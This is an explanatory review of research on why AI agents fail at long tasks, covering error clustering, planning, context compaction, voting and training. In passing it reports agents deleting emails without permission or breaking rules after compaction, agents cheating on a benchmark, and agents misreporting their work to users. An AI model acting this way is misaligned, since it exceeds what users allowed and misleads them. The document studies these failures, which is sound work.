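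Naam derived the 26.7-hour figure from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR did not measure it. If the slope were 0.6, a working week at 50% success would correspond to only about 8 hours at 80%, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. But 8 hours is still 40 times as long as 12 minutes. Naam's comparison for matching models gives similar ratios, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

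Impossible tasks could account for some of the rest, an objection that Naam also discusses. If 15% of the requests at a company have no solution, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR's tasks, by contrast, have clear criteria for success and go through quality checks. A low horizon inside a company could therefore partly reflect what employees ask for. That wouldn't make the agents more useful to those employees, who don't know in advance which requests are impossible.

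Another kind of test compares agents' work with a workplace standard instead of converting the results into hours. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work and compared the results with the standard Epoch expects of its employees. All six fell short, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

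This is good evidence that a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short at a job. But it covers only one organisation's work, and a result can be useful without meeting an employee's standard. For example, an agent's draft that needs an hour of corrections could still save a researcher most of a day.

### Tasks that take weeks or months

Agents have also completed some projects that would have taken a person weeks or months. Cotra mentions a web browser, a compiler for the programming language C, and a large game converted to a new platform. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than one would expect from the time horizons measured then. These projects had unusually precise specifications. An agent that builds a C compiler can look up what the language requires and test its work against existing programs, whereas an agent asked to improve a company's website has to find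 out what counts as an improvement.

Cotra also questions whether the time horizon still makes sense for tasks this long. Two people can't usefully split the debugging of one failed test because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A simple browser game that takes a day to build is a little easier to divide, though its parts keep affecting one another. A month-long project often has parts that different people can work on at the same time, such as the checkout page and the stock list of an online shop. Few projects seem to require a year of continuous thought by one person, although a mathematician's work on a single conjecture may be an exception.

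If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that can reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a large project still need a sense of the whole. Dividing six months of work cleanly enough that workers could do their parts without that sense might itself take two months.

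One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need. A thousand independent one-hour problems would then count as a one-hour task, since a thousand people could solve them at once, but the mathematician's conjecture might still take a year.

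## Why do agents fail more as tasks get longer?

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent of one another, the agent completes a 100-step task with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, express this relationship as the number of steps $H_s$ at which the chance of success falls to $s$:

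$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p},$$

where $p$ is the chance of getting one step right. With $p = 0.99$, the agent has even odds of finishing a task of 69 steps. With $p = 0.999$, it has even odds at 693 steps. A test of single steps would hardly register this improvement, but it makes the manageable task ten times as long.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's results, using minutes of human working time instead of steps. A constant risk of failure per minute fitted the results well. If the risk is constant, each agent has a half-life, which is the amount of extra work that halves its chance of success. Ord later concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on.

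*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that time-horizon curves can't establish that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task, because the curves compare different tasks. If half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half carry a 50% risk, the agent succeeds at 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. The relative fall in the success rate is 24% from one hour to two but only 19% from two hours to three, although the hourly risk within each task never changes. The fall shrinks because low-risk tasks make up a larger share of the agent's successes as tasks get longer.

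Zhao also gave two open reasoning models short and long versions of the same problems and compared their accuracy on the first steps, which were identical in both versions. Doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy on those first steps in all four experiments. Much of the drop seemed to come from the models having to look things up in longer lists. A step can therefore be harder just because it belongs to a longer task, and the simple formula doesn't account for this.

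### Mistakes come in clusters

The formula also assumes that agents never repair a mistake and that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely. Both assumptions are wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs by agents built on Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and several open models. The coding and computer-use runs had human-checked labels that marked each step as correct or incorrect.

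| | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Task solved despite a first mistake | 72% | 19% |

If each coding step depends only on the step before it, these rates imply that about 4.8% of steps are wrong and 39% of 30-step runs contain no mistakes. If mistakes were equally common but independent, only 23% of runs would be flawless. Clustering therefore produces more perfect runs, but also more runs with many mistakes.

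*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes tests in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection with how full the context window was.

Mistakes may cluster partly because some tasks are too hard for the agent, which then makes many mistakes in a row even if none of them causes the next. Rahman and colleagues had models classify each mistake as fresh or as a consequence of an earlier one, and the fresh share fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. This suggests that mistakes do cause further mistakes, although it relies on the models' judgement of causes. About 43% of failed runs had no single turning point, so the first mistake doesn't always decide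 the outcome.

Feedback probably explains the large difference in recovery between coding and computer-use agents. Coding agents failed to notice their first mistake through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, but a failing test or an error message often exposed it. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had no comparable way to check a correction. When no visible fault alerted them, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven.

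Newer models seem better at changing course. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared failed runs by an early GPT-4 model with those of a later model. The later model adapted to its mistakes much more often instead of repeating failed actions, but agents still struggled when feedback was unclear.

### Mistakes in the record

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models would fail at long tasks even if they didn't have to plan. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned each of a set of common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model had all the knowledge it needed and received the plan one step at a time.

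Among models of 4 to 32 billion parameters that answered without reasoning first, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Larger models went longer without a mistake, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier errors carrying over can't alone explain the decline.

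The growing length of the context could explain the decline, and so could the mistakes it contained. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen proportion of wrong answers. They then tested the models at turn 100:

- With a flawless record, the smaller models were still less accurate than on the first turn, so length alone did some harm.
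- With more wrong answers in the record, accuracy fell further.
- Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 stayed almost perfect with a flawless record, but wrong answers still made them worse.

Mistakes early in a task make a language model more likely to make further mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. The model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and a list of wrong answers is likely to continue with another wrong answer.

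The experiment doesn't show that a model responds to mistakes because they are its own, although the name suggests this. The researchers wrote the wrong answers and placed them in the model's turns, much like a prefill. They varied how many mistakes the record contained, not who appeared to have made them. The same wrong answers might do as much harm if the record attributed them to a colleague.

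Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained to reason were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every answer was right. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. The setup also removed their earlier reasoning from the context, so they started each turn fresh. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers. An agent that edits files can't always ignore its earlier actions, because what it should do next depends on them.

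Reasoning also let models carry out many more steps in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers without reasoning. GPT-5 used reasoning to complete 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432. If every step were equally reliable, the formula would imply about one mistake in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 2,000 for Claude. Newer models have surpassed these 2025 models, so the exact limits are out of date.

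Self-conditioning is also harder to isolate in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed agent runs and judged that 20% to 48% of failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled it. But they counted cases such as repeated actions and misjudged progress, which can have other causes.

Long histories can also harm agents in other ways. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes web agents that succeeded at 40% to 50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% when the same tasks were part of a longer history. The agents lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops, even though the context still contained the information they needed.

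### When the best-looking step is a mistake

An agent that has to choose its own steps can also fail by considering only the next one. Suppose it must book the cheapest round trip and has to fly home from the airport it flew to. If it picks the cheapest outbound flight without checking return fares, the whole trip may cost more than one through another airport.

| Destination | Outbound fare | Return fare | Total |
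|---|---|---|---|
| Northern airport | £60 | £300 | £360 |
| Southern airport | £100 | £120 | £220 |

An agent that compares only the outbound fares books the northern airport. If the ticket is non-refundable, it can't correct the mistake when it sees the return fare. An agent that looks one step ahead compares

$$c(s,a) + \min_{a'} c(s',a'),$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the cost of action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is the state that the action leads to. It books the southern airport and saves £140.

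*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that step-by-step reasoning makes language-model agents choose whichever next step looks best at the time. The researchers tested this with questions that require following links through a database of facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. Every question came with a part of the database that contained a route to the answer, so the agent could always succeed. The researchers also identified traps, which are first steps that scored well but led away from the answer.

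The researchers compared four ways of choosing a route. The simplest takes the best-scoring next step. Beam search keeps several routes open but ranks them by the scores of their individual steps. Lookahead simulates a few steps before choosing. Their own method, FLARE, simulates many routes, scores each route as a whole and uses those scores to choose the next step. It plans again after each step.

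| | Best next step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell for a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovered after first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Beam search fell for more traps than the simplest method, so keeping more options open doesn't help an agent that ranks them badly. When the first step was forced, all the methods did equally well after a correct step and all failed after a trap, which is good evidence that the early choice caused the later failure. On the question set with the lowest scores, FLARE raised average accuracy from 59.8% to 71.8%.

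The paper also proves that for any agent that chooses steps only by their immediate scores, there is an environment where it earns nothing while a better plan earns an arbitrarily large reward. This is a worst-case result, and it applies to language models only if their reasoning ignores later consequences. A model can take these into account, for example by comparing return fares while it reasons about the outbound flight. In the planning tests with formal tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 found valid plans of hundreds of steps without an outside search program.

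One of the paper's results also weakens its claim that reasoning isn't planning. In a simulated household, FLARE raised an agent's success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%, but a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4%. Wang, Wu and colleagues say that this model partly looks ahead. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed, so they are weaker evidence that current agents make short-sighted choices than that such choices do harm.

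Lookahead also requires an agent to know where each step leads. In the fact database, the agent could find out by following the links. But an agent deciding whether to delete a folder has to predict the consequences, and a wrong prediction can make a bad step look safe.

### The HORIZON study

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines where and why agents fail as tasks get longer. Its benchmark, HORIZON, defines a task's length as the fewest actions an ideal agent would need. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under \$200 has a length of eight, even if an agent takes more actions to do it.

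For websites and operating systems, researchers started with tasks that GPT-5-mini always solved. They then lengthened tasks in two ways. In operating systems and databases, they added necessary steps, such as checking permissions or filtering records. On websites and with simulated robot arms, they joined separate tasks into one.

GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 36.3% of 3,132 runs. Success collapsed over a fairly narrow range of task lengths rather than falling steadily. The collapse came very early on websites and later in operating systems and databases, so no single number of steps marks the limit. On robot-arm tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 92.6% on the shortest tasks to 40.7%, 25.9% and finally 7.4%, while Claude's fell from 96.3% to 3.7%. Independent mistakes can't easily explain this, since four separate tasks with a 92.6% chance each would all succeed 74%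 of the time.

But the robot test didn't let the model react to what happened, which is an important part of an agent's work. The model wrote its entire plan before the robot moved, so if the robot failed to pick up a cube, the model couldn't tell it to try again. The steep fall is therefore better evidence about planning in one go than about agents that observe the result of each action.

To explain the failures, Wang, Bai and colleagues sorted them into seven kinds. The examples below come from their paper.

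| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | A command fails for lack of permission, but the agent continues as if it had worked |
| Instruction | A robot must put a block in a bowl of a different colour but chooses the matching bowl |
| False assumption | An agent assumes that every database table records when each entry was created |
| Planning error | An agent deletes a backup before it has finished transferring the data |
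| Catastrophic forgetting | An agent adds a refurbished product to the basket, although the instruction to buy new is still in its context |
| History error accumulation | An agent forgets to filter out deleted records and bases every later analysis on the result |
| Memory limitation | An agent loses earlier figures because they no longer fit in its context window |

Planning errors were the most common failure for both models, at 64.9% of GPT's failures and 46.5% of Claude's. Memory limitations made up 18.3% of GPT's failures but only 2.2% of Claude's. Claude more often had trouble with the environment (32.5%) or the instruction (16.5%).

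Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, but they report each failure type's share by domain and by model, not by task length, so their figures don't show this growth. Their emphasis on catastrophic forgetting is also hard to justify, because forgetting and false assumptions together made up only 2.5% of GPT's failures and 4.4% of Claude's.

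Accumulated errors accounted for 0.1% of failures in operating-system tasks and none elsewhere. This seems to contradict the evidence that mistakes lead to more mistakes, but the way failures were labeled may explain the difference. The researchers looked for the cause at the point where a run went wrong. If a bad plan led to twenty further errors, the run could be labeled a planning error and the twenty errors would not be counted.

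The labels are uncertain because a language model assigned them. The researchers compared its labels with one person's on 40 failed runs, about 2% of the total. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.84, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Two people agreed with each other less, with a kappa of 0.61, so the categories leave room for interpretation.

Model judges also have the most difficulty with long runs. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), judges' accuracy at finding the first error dropped by 11 to 22 percentage points on the longest quarter of runs. Rahman and colleagues tested six strong judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and none found the exact first mistake in more than a third of coding or computer-use runs.

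Rahman and colleagues nevertheless found some independent evidence that planning matters. People located the first mistake in each run that went wrong, and models classified 46% of these mistakes as errors of reasoning or planning. HORIZON's percentages are less likely to last. Some of its captions give different names for its two models (GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), but newer models have surpassed all four.

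### Losing track of one's own effects

Short-sighted planning has little to do with a sense of agency, since an agent can know exactly which flight it booked and still have chosen badly. Several other failures look more closely related, but none of these studies tested for a sense of agency, so the connection is an interpretation of the cases they describe.

The agent that continues after a command fails for lack of permission has predicted an effect but hasn't compared the prediction with the result. It acts as if it had made a change that never happened. In another HORIZON example, an agent made the opposite mistake. It wrote a list of files to a new file, which produces no output on the screen. The command worked, but the agent took the empty screen to mean that there were no files and answered "0" without checking the new file.

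In a third example, an agent clicked "Cancel" on a customer's order, confirmed the cancellation and then reported that the order "is already canceled". The researchers counted this as a failure because the task required a one-word answer. The word "already" may only be careless phrasing, but it makes the order sound as if it had been cancelled before the agent started, so a user who read the report wouldn't know that the agent had cancelled it.

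Agents can also misread changes made by others. Wang, Bai and colleagues give the example of an agent that reorganises files while a synchronisation program renames and moves the same folders. The agent treats the "file not found" errors as temporary and keeps working from its old picture of the folders. An agent could also mistake someone else's change for its own. If a user repaired a fault while a coding agent was working on it, the tests would pass and the agent might conclude that its own patch had succeeded.

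*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a case in which an agent's own actions left it stuck. In a simulated software company, the agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent a question addressed to Alex to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Two later observations contained evidence of what had gone wrong, but the agent never used them. If it had checked what it had done, it could have found that it had never asked Alex.

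Wang, Wen and colleagues had a Claude model analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted an agent's mistaken belief before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures cover all kinds of mistaken belief, including wrong facts from a website, so they don't show how often agents were wrong about their own actions. HORIZON's environment category, which covers 44.3% of Claude's failures in operating systems, has the same limitation because it includes both agents' misjudgments of a command's effect and disturbances that no agent caused.

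## How do current designs keep an agent on course?

Developers can make an agent more reliable on long tasks by changing its harness or by training the model further. Most changes to the harness either control what is in the model's context at each step or catch mistakes before later steps build on them.

### Plans that the agent revises

An agent can write a full plan before it starts, or decide each step after seeing the result of the last one. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of research on long tasks, describe an experiment that compared the two approaches on tasks that required calling data tools. Agents that wrote a full plan and revised it only when necessary were as accurate as agents that reasoned before every action, but used a third to a half as many tokens.

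Those tasks were well defined, so a plan made at the start was likely to remain usable. An agent that explores an unfamiliar codebase will have to revise its plan more often. More detailed plans aren't always better, because the guidance for a step may no longer fit when the agent reaches it. A plan also helps only while the agent can still read it, which becomes a problem when the context window fills up.

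### Summarising a full context

*CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured how much compaction helps an agent on tasks that outgrow its context window. The agent, built on the model Kimi K2.7, rewrote 50 GPU programs to run faster. Without compaction, 98% of runs filled the window before the 200-step limit, and the average speedup was 1.30-fold. With compaction, the average speedup was 2.23-fold after 200 steps and 3.58-fold after 400.

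Their method keeps parts of the record instead of summarizing it: the task description, the latest turns, the start of each earlier thought, a short form of each tool call and any short tool results. At the next compaction, it discards the older extracts and makes new ones from the work done since. This avoids summaries of summaries, which lose more detail each time. But an ordinary summary did nearly as well on the chip programs (3.47-fold), so most of the gain came from being able to continue at all.

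The method matters more when the context limit is small. On a set of terminal tasks with a 16,000-token limit, Kimi K2.6 solved 61.4% with extracts and 55.5% with summaries, compared with 59.2% with its full context window. With an 8,000-token limit, it solved 50.0% with extracts and 43.0% with summaries.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on long research and programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same whether compaction started at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. On one benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 out of 1 with the lowest limit and about 0.60 with limits of 260,000 or more. None of the other compaction methods beat the default, in which the model summarises its own work.

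Salle and colleagues think incomplete summaries do unusually little harm in these benchmarks. The goal never changes and the agent's progress is saved on disk, so the agent can recover most of what a summary omits by reading its own files. Decisions and instructions that exist only in the conversation are easier to lose.

### What one coding agent lost

A task that fails after compaction may have failed for another reason, as the guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) therefore restarted one real coding session many times from just before its first compaction, changing only how the harness compacted it.

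The user had complained that text copied from a terminal program came with stray line breaks and spaces. The agent, running on the open model Qwen3.8-27B, had worked out in its reasoning that an extension could reach the program's own copy function and clean the text there, but it had not yet written any code. In the original session, the agent forgot this decision after compaction, built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the better solution was impossible.

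The table compares the harness's standard summary with a method that Woolford and Suzuki designed, which keeps more of the original record.

| Part of the record | Standard summary | Woolford and Suzuki's method |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Reworded | Kept word for word |
| Agent's visible comments | Reworded | Kept word for word |
| Tool calls | Reworded | A short form of each call |
| Agent's reasoning | Left out | Left out, but a search tool can retrieve it |
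| Runs that kept to the decision | 13 of 35 | 24 of 35 |

Without compaction, the agent kept to its decision in all 15 runs. In six of them it raised the same doubts that ended many of the other runs, but it still had the reasoning that had settled those doubts and went ahead.

In 26 of 35 runs, the standard summary also introduced a false claim, flatly stating that an extension couldn't change the copied text, although the agent had concluded the opposite. Some agents then mistook this claim for their own finding. One wrote, "I confirmed earlier there's no public API". The false claim doesn't explain the failures by itself, because its presence in a summary had no clear link to whether Qwen kept to its decision.

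Woolford and Suzuki blocked the search tool from returning any reasoning, which removed the wording of the decision, but the agent still kept to it in 40 of 70 runs. The record contained a comment in which the agent said it would check how extensions connect to the terminal interface, and in many runs it worked out its earlier plan from that comment. In a repeat with GPT-6.1 Terra, the agent kept to the decision in 14 of 20 runs with the restricted search tool and in none of 20 with the standard summary.

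Woolford and Suzuki registered their main tests in advance and used scorers who didn't know which method each run had used. But all the runs start from one session, so the results show that compaction can erase a settled intention but don't show how often this happens.

### How a lost rule leads to a wrong action

When a summary of the conversation omits a user's rule, the agent may break it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. The harness then compacted the conversation into a summary, and the user sent a message such as "continue". The agent deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction.

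*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents break rules after compaction because the rules are missing from the summary. Agents had to follow a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later received a request that would break it. Seven models never broke a rule that was in their context, but after compaction they broke rules 30% of the time. One of these models, GLM-5.1, also obeyed the rules in a long conversation without compaction, so length alone didn't cause the violations. It broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left the rule out, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

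The model that writes the summary also matters. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53% when it worked from summaries by a DeepSeek model.

Estimates of how often summaries drop instructions vary widely. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of the instructions inserted into long conversations, while Salle and colleagues found that 81% survived in real coding sessions. Wang and colleagues mostly tested small or open models and built many of their conversations by joining unrelated ones, which probably explains part of the difference.

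Summaries also lose some kinds of instruction more often than others. In the real sessions, they dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Losses also build up over repeated summaries. In a programming benchmark with three rules against cheating, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two. But the agents that cheated on that benchmark had started before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why they began.

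The harness can store rules separately and add them back after every compaction. In Chen's experiment this took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. Wang and colleagues built a program that picks out users' instructions and keeps them in a list, and over 90% of instructions then survived. But having the rule in the context isn't always enough. In the email test, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the user repeated the instruction after compaction. In one session, the summary had wrongly described the job as deleting promotional emails and spam, which may have made the agent less likely to follow the repeated instruction.

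### Notes and saved history

A harness can also save the whole conversation to a file before compacting it, so in principle the agent loses nothing. But Salle and colleagues found no improvement, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one benchmark fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

A saved record helps only if the agent realises that something is missing and looks for it. In Woolford and Suzuki's experiment, agents used the search tool 37 times, but 29 of these searches were for exact tool outputs and only eight were for information about the design or earlier decisions. Six of those eight returned the original plan, and five of the six agents that saw it followed it.

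These agents had instructions that explained what the harness had removed and how to recover it. When Woolford and Suzuki took the instructions away, agents again made 37 searches, but none were about the design. The number of runs in which the agent kept to the decision fell from 24 to 20 of 35, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Tests, repeated attempts and restarts

Asking a model to check its own reasoning doesn't reliably improve its answers unless the model gets outside evidence, according to the research that Chen and colleagues survey. In one comparison of three models, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest model corrected 16.7%. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes are harder for them to find.

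A test provides outside evidence because it runs the code, but it covers only the cases its writer thought of. Researchers who inspected successful patches on the SWE-bench programming benchmark by hand found that 31% had passed only because the tests were too weak.

Another approach is to run the agent on a task several times and choose the best result. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small program to choose among three attempts by Kimi K2.6, based partly on how much the attempts agreed with one another. This raised the success rate on the terminal tasks from 61.4% to 69.7%. At least one of the three attempts was correct on 74.2% of tasks, so the program sometimes chose a wrong attempt when a correct one was available.

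If an agent goes wrong halfway through, the harness can return it to a saved state instead of starting over. The SWE-Replay method starts new attempts from selected points in earlier ones, which takes less computation than repeating the whole task. The saved state has to include the files as well as the conversation, because otherwise the agent's record of its changes would no longer match the files. To restart their session, Woolford and Suzuki restored the conversation, the project's files, the agent's home and temporary folders, and the terminal log.

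Restoring files can't undo an email the agent has sent. If the agent resumes from a point before it sent the email, its context won't show that the email was sent, and the agent may send it again. The harness therefore needs to log such actions and keep the log intact when it rewinds the agent.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) splits a task into single steps and puts each step to a vote. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves.

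For each move, their system worked as follows:

1. A fresh call to the model received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It saw none of the earlier history.
2. The model replied with the next move and the position that would result.
3. The system discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were more often wrong.
4. It kept asking until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other answer, and passed the resulting position to the next call.

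Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The chance that the right answer wins is then

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If $p = 0.99$, the fraction in brackets is $1/99$, so each extra vote of lead makes an error about 99 times less likely. The last column follows from applying the formula to every move in the puzzle.

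| Lead required ($k$) | Error rate per step | Chance of solving the puzzle without error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that made about one error in 1,000 short answers, so a lead of three votes was enough. The system solved the puzzle without an error. Most steps needed only three votes, although one took 18 rounds.

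The steps have to be small. If one reply had to contain 1,000 moves and each was 99% reliable, the whole reply would be right only about once in 23,000 tries. The correct answer would rarely appear at all, let alone win by three votes. The computation needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of moves per reply. With one move per reply, it grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

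Voting also requires that the right answer is the most likely one at every step and that separate calls don't tend to make the same mistake. This held well for the puzzle. In two separate runs on 10,000 sample steps, no step went wrong in both.

Few real tasks are as easy to divide and check as this puzzle. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model didn't have to find one. Each step depended only on the current position and the last move, and the system could compare answers exactly. In coding, by contrast, two good patches for the same bug may have almost no lines in common, and an agent often can't list its steps in advance because it doesn't yet know where the bug is. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let models vote on how to divide a task, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

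### Training on long tasks

Developers can also train the model itself on long tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. This is difficult because a long task may give only one reward, at the end, for hundreds of choices.

Suppose a coding agent makes eight attempts of 100 steps each, and two of them pass the tests. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the average reward is 0.25. A simple method gives every step the difference between its attempt's reward and the average, so each step in a successful attempt gets +0.75 and each step in a failed one gets −0.25. If a successful attempt edited the wrong file at step 10 and repaired it at step 30, the wrong edit gets the same credit as the repair. If a failed attempt had 99 good steps and one fatal one, all 100 lose credit equally. These errors partly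 cancel out over many attempts, but longer tasks need more attempts for that to happen.

Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Chen and colleagues describe several ways to reduce it. One is to divide an attempt into segments and judge each separately. For example, a developer could restart the agent several times from the beginning of a segment and several times from its end. If 20% of runs succeed from the beginning and 60% from the end, the segment raised the chance of success by 40 percentage points and gets credit for that increase. Another method compares related attempts, because a single attempt doesn't show what would have happened after a different choice.

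A second approach rewards individual steps. In an early study of mathematical reasoning, judging every step worked significantly better than judging only the final answer, but it took 800,000 human labels. Newer methods for agents instead use models to score how much progress each step makes or to check the step against written criteria. These models may reward steps that look sensible over steps that are correct, so some methods also check the models' scores against other evidence.

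*AutoCompact* (2026) trains a coding agent to decide when to compact, or summarise, its own work, while always keeping the original task unchanged. The agent first learns from examples in which a judge has corrected the timing, the summary and the actions that follow. It then learns by reinforcement, with success on the whole task as the reward. When the researchers ignored the trained model's requests to compact, its success rate fell, so compaction contributed to the result.

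But a reward for finishing the task can't teach an agent to preserve a rule that no test checks. An agent that drops "don't touch the payment code" from its summary still gets full reward if the tests pass. Tests of the finished program are least likely to cover the instructions that summaries most often omit.

### How much comes from the model, and how much from the harness?

Most studies that run several models in several harnesses find that the model matters more than the harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites results in which one model's scores had a range of 4.9 percentage points across five harnesses, while the scores of twelve models in one harness had a range of 16.8. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated that the range across models was 5.2 times the range across harnesses.

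*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) attributed 53% of the differences in coding agents' ability to the model, 38% to the harness and 9% to the particular pairing. But many models had run in only one harness, and many harnesses with only one model, so their effects are hard to separate. In the subset where every model had run in at least two harnesses and every harness with at least two models, the shares were 81% for the model, 14% for the harness and 5% for the pairing.

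*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues the opposite. It cites tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness made for software engineering and 34% in a general-purpose one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both findings can be right, because an unsuitable harness can greatly reduce a good model's performance, while the differences among harnesses that suit the task are often small.

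The harness may also matter less for stronger models. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on SWE-bench ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested this with ten models and seven harnesses. The results of higher-scoring models varied less between harnesses on one measure of success, but not on a stricter one.

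The harness can change how many tokens an agent uses even when it hardly changes the score. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Kimi K3 scored similarly in three harnesses but used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one and 2.6 million in another.

These comparisons mostly use tasks of moderate length. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, runs on chip programs could be 15 to 70 times as long as a typical run on SWE-bench or the terminal tasks. Adding compaction to the same model in those runs raised the speedup after 200 steps from 1.30-fold to 2.23-fold. The harness probably contributes more once a task no longer fits in the context window, so the small contribution measured in the other studies may not hold for the longest tasks.

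*What Does a Harness Buy?* reports that models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. Some of a model's apparent ability can therefore be familiarity with a particular set of tools.

### Learning between sessions

An agent's weights usually stay the same from one session to the next, so anything it learns has to be stored outside them. Zhu and Cai describe Reflexion, an early system in which a model wrote down what had gone wrong in a failed attempt and read these notes before trying again. Voyager played Minecraft and saved programs that had worked, such as one for making a tool, to reuse in later tasks.

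Such notes can save an agent a good deal of repeated work. A coding agent can record how to run a project's tests, which approach failed and why, or what the user prefers. People can also read, correct or delete the notes, which they can't easily do with knowledge stored in a model's weights.

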